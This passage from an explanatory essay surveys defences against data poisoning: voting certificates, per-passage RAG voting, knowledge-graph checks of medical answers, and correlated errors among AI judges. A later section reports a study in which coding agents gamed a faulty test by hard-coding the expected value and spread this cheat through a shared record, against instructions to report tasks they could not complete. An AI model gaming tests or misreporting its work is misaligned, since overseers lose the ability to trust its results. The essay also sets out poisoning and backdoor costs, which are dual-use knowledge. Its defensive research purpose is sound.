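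This guarantee, which Levine and Feizi call a certificate, applies to an individual input rather than to average accuracy. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate also covers backdoors planted through training data. If 38 of the 50 models still answer "cat" when the picture contains a trigger, 12 or fewer poisoned items cannot have decided the result. But the certificate shows only that the answer would have been the same without those items, and that answer may still be wrong.

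The drawback is that each model sees only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi ran their tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes on which ordinary networks score above 90%. The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed items that the vote could withstand and still be right on at least half of the test pictures.

| Data | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
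|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Each of the 3,000 models trained on about 20 images of digits and was right slightly less than half the time. Together they were right 93.4% of the time because their errors were fairly independent. On CIFAR-10, splitting the data further made the models so inaccurate that the guarantee got worse.

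Dividing the training data lowers accuracy much less if the attacker can change only labels, as a hired rater might. Every model can then learn from all the pictures, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models trained this way scored 89.0%, and for half the test pictures the vote withstood 392 changed labels.

A language model would need far more protection than most of these tests achieved. In models of several sizes, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. Withstanding that many would take at least 500 models, even if they all otherwise agreed. If a developer split a corpus of 260 billion tokens among them, each would get 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, while the full corpus is enough for 13 billion. Splitting the corpus would reduce accuracy most on rare facts.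 If 100 pages mention a minor drug, only about 18% of the 500 models would have even one of those pages in their training data, and the rest would have to guess.

Splitting the data may also protect better in practice than the certificate guarantees, because the certificate assumes that one poisoned item is enough to change a model's answer. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents failed to plant the backdoor. If 250 documents were spread over 50 models, each would train on about five, which would probably have no effect. An attacker who knew the hash function could win the vote by placing 250 documents in each of 26 parts, but that would take 6,500 documents.

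Later methods improve the guarantee somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives each item to several models. A poisoned item then reaches more models, but some of them will already be wrong about a given input, so the attacker gains less from it. There may be little room for further improvement. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if accurate prediction needs n clean examples, no method can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned ones in a training set of N. Splitting the data into parts of n examples and training a separate model on each comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided each model learns as efficiently as possible. The conjecture also explains why simple digits were much easier to protect than CIFAR-10 pictures.

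### Answering from each document separately

Voting can also protect a model that answers from retrieved documents, without retraining it. A model usually reads all the retrieved passages together, so one planted passage can affect how it uses the others. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had the model answer from each passage separately and then combined the answers, counting votes for multiple-choice questions. If the genuine passages give the leading answer two more votes than the next, one planted passage cannot change the result.

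Free-text answers are harder to count, because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One of their methods extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again. Another method has the model read each passage separately, then adds up the probabilities the model gives each possible next token. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any total, however persuasive it is.

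Xiang and colleagues tested the defence on two small open models, using ten passages per question from Google Search, one of them malicious. They could guarantee a right answer, whatever the malicious passage contained, for 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer ones. Against two known attacks, accuracy on the short-answer questions was 51–72%, well above the guarantee. The models gave the attacker's chosen answer at most 15% of the time, compared with up to 97% without the defence.

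Without an attack, the defence usually reduced accuracy on short answers only slightly, and the largest loss was seven percentage points. Quality fell more on longer answers. In one case, the keyword method cut the average score for short biographies from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. Answering also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. Isolation must also work poorly for questions that require facts from two documents. Reading the passages in groups of three removed the seven-point loss, but it weakened the guarantee because there were fewer votes.

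The defence had no guarantee when five of the ten passages were malicious, so it relies on the search engine to keep most planted pages out of the results. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, five planted passages could fill every place in the results. Models also already give too much weight to repeated text, and isolation does not correct this, because two copies of a page get two votes.

### Checking medical answers against a knowledge graph

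A developer can also check a finished answer against a separate reference. In January 2025, Alber and colleagues published a study of medical misinformation that tested both a poisoning attack and this kind of check. They poisoned the Pile, a widely used training dataset that includes biomedical papers from PubMed. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they generated 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation required 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each and led to 4.8% more harmful content in the model's output.

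This attack needs no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asks about the subject. According to TechSpot, the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the team used, so these standard tests did not detect the attack. TechSpot also reports that neither careful prompting nor further training on instructions repaired the models.

The check uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. A program finds the medical terms in the model's answer and compares the phrases that connect them with the links in the graph. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, give its recall as 91.9% and its precision as 81.3%. In other words, it caught about 92 of every 100 harmful statements, and about 19 of every 100 statements it flagged were harmless.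 (Their combined score of 85.7% implies a precision closer to 80%.)

The share of false alarms would be much higher if harmful statements were rare. If half the statements in the test were harmful, the precision implies that the check flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only 1% of a model's statements were harmful, 1,000 statements would produce about 9 correct alarms and 209 false ones. Doctors would soon ignore the check, though it might still help choose which answers to send for a slower review.

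The check also depends on an accurate graph. If a link is missing because the finding is new, the check must either flag a true statement or let through statements it cannot confirm. An attacker may also be able to add false links, since people build many of these graphs from published papers. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues examined whether text generated by a language model could corrupt such a graph. A fake paper that entered both the training data and the graph could cause the model to learn an error and make the check approve it. A graph that experts had checked against clinical evidence would be safer, but they would have to keep checking it as medicine changed.

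### How alike models' errors are

Many developers check one model's answers with another model, or with a panel of them, because this is cheap and works on any subject. They often choose models from different companies, hoping they will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random.

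Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, it overrated models weaker than itself because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

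A standard formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into an effective number of independent votes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the judges count as about n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. With r = 0.4, five judges count as 1.9, and adding more judges cannot raise the effective number above 2.5.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven companies, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

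Kohli counted an answer as right if it was the most common choice among 100 human annotators, but people often disagree about such sentences. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be defensible readings that most annotators did not choose. This is less of a concern for questions with agreed answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

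Panels can still be worth using. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judges of online shopping data were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel did better than any single member. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another from the same family.

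Choosing a second checker whose errors are less correlated with the first's may not reduce the false claims that both accept if the new checker is less accurate. Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of false claims. If the correlation is 0.3, both will accept 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 3.7%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used the general form of this calculation to compare 15 open models. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false.

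They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model separately about two opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, both must have accepted a false one. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. It therefore works worst on models trained to be consistent, since nearly all their remaining errors are of that kind.

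None of these studies established how much of the correlation comes from shared training data. Shared data must account for some of it, since developers collect much of the same web text. An attacker who publishes false pages could mislead both a model and the model checking it, even if different companies trained them. The measured correlations may understate this risk, because the studies measured ordinary mistakes, while an attacker's false pages all support the same wrong answer.

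### Agents that read each other's work

Models can also lose their independence after training, when they work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code for particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the value the test expected.

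Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a record of earlier programs, where an automatic check labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. When the check had wrongly accepted one teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. A warning from an honest agent worked well if the record had not labelled the cheat, and 20% of agents then cheated. If the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

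Most of the 17 experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Behaviour also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating depended on the task too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

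The agents in these experiments wrote programs rather than judging them, but reviewers that read each other's verdicts might well influence one another in a similar way. A developer who wants several opinions should therefore collect all of them before showing any reviewer what the others said. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, though Vaid did not test this.

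### Measurement and replication

A new measurement does not depend on what anyone has published. If a manufacturer fills the web with denials of a drug's side effect, several models and a knowledge graph may all repeat the denials, but doctors can still find the side effect by giving the drug to patients and recording what happens. This is slow and expensive. If the side effect occurs in one patient in 100, they need about 300 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and more to show that the drug caused it.

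Repeating a measurement helps only if the second attempt could avoid the first one's error. In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos, a type of subatomic particle, had apparently arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. They repeated the test with a different beam that November and got nearly the same result. The main cause was a loose cable in their timing system, which had affected both runs. ICARUS, a separate detector in the same laboratory, found no such effect.

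Replicating a study, which means repeating it with new data, tests whether its result holds up. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported on attempts to replicate 100 published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the replications did. A model trained on the original papers would have learned many results that might not hold up, and checking its answers against the same papers would have confirmed them. Rerunning a study's calculations on its original data takes much less work than replication, but it checks only the computation, so it would not detect invented data.

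An attacker can tamper with instruments as well as text, as the Paris case may show, but usually has to reach each instrument separately, while publishing a thousand false web pages takes little more effort than publishing one. Nearby weather stations were useful in Paris because warming one thermometer does not affect the others.

Developers can measure or replicate only a small sample of claims. That sample needs to include some claims on which all their models agree, because otherwise developers will never find the errors that the models share. Many would naturally focus on the claims on which the models disagree, since those are plainly doubtful.
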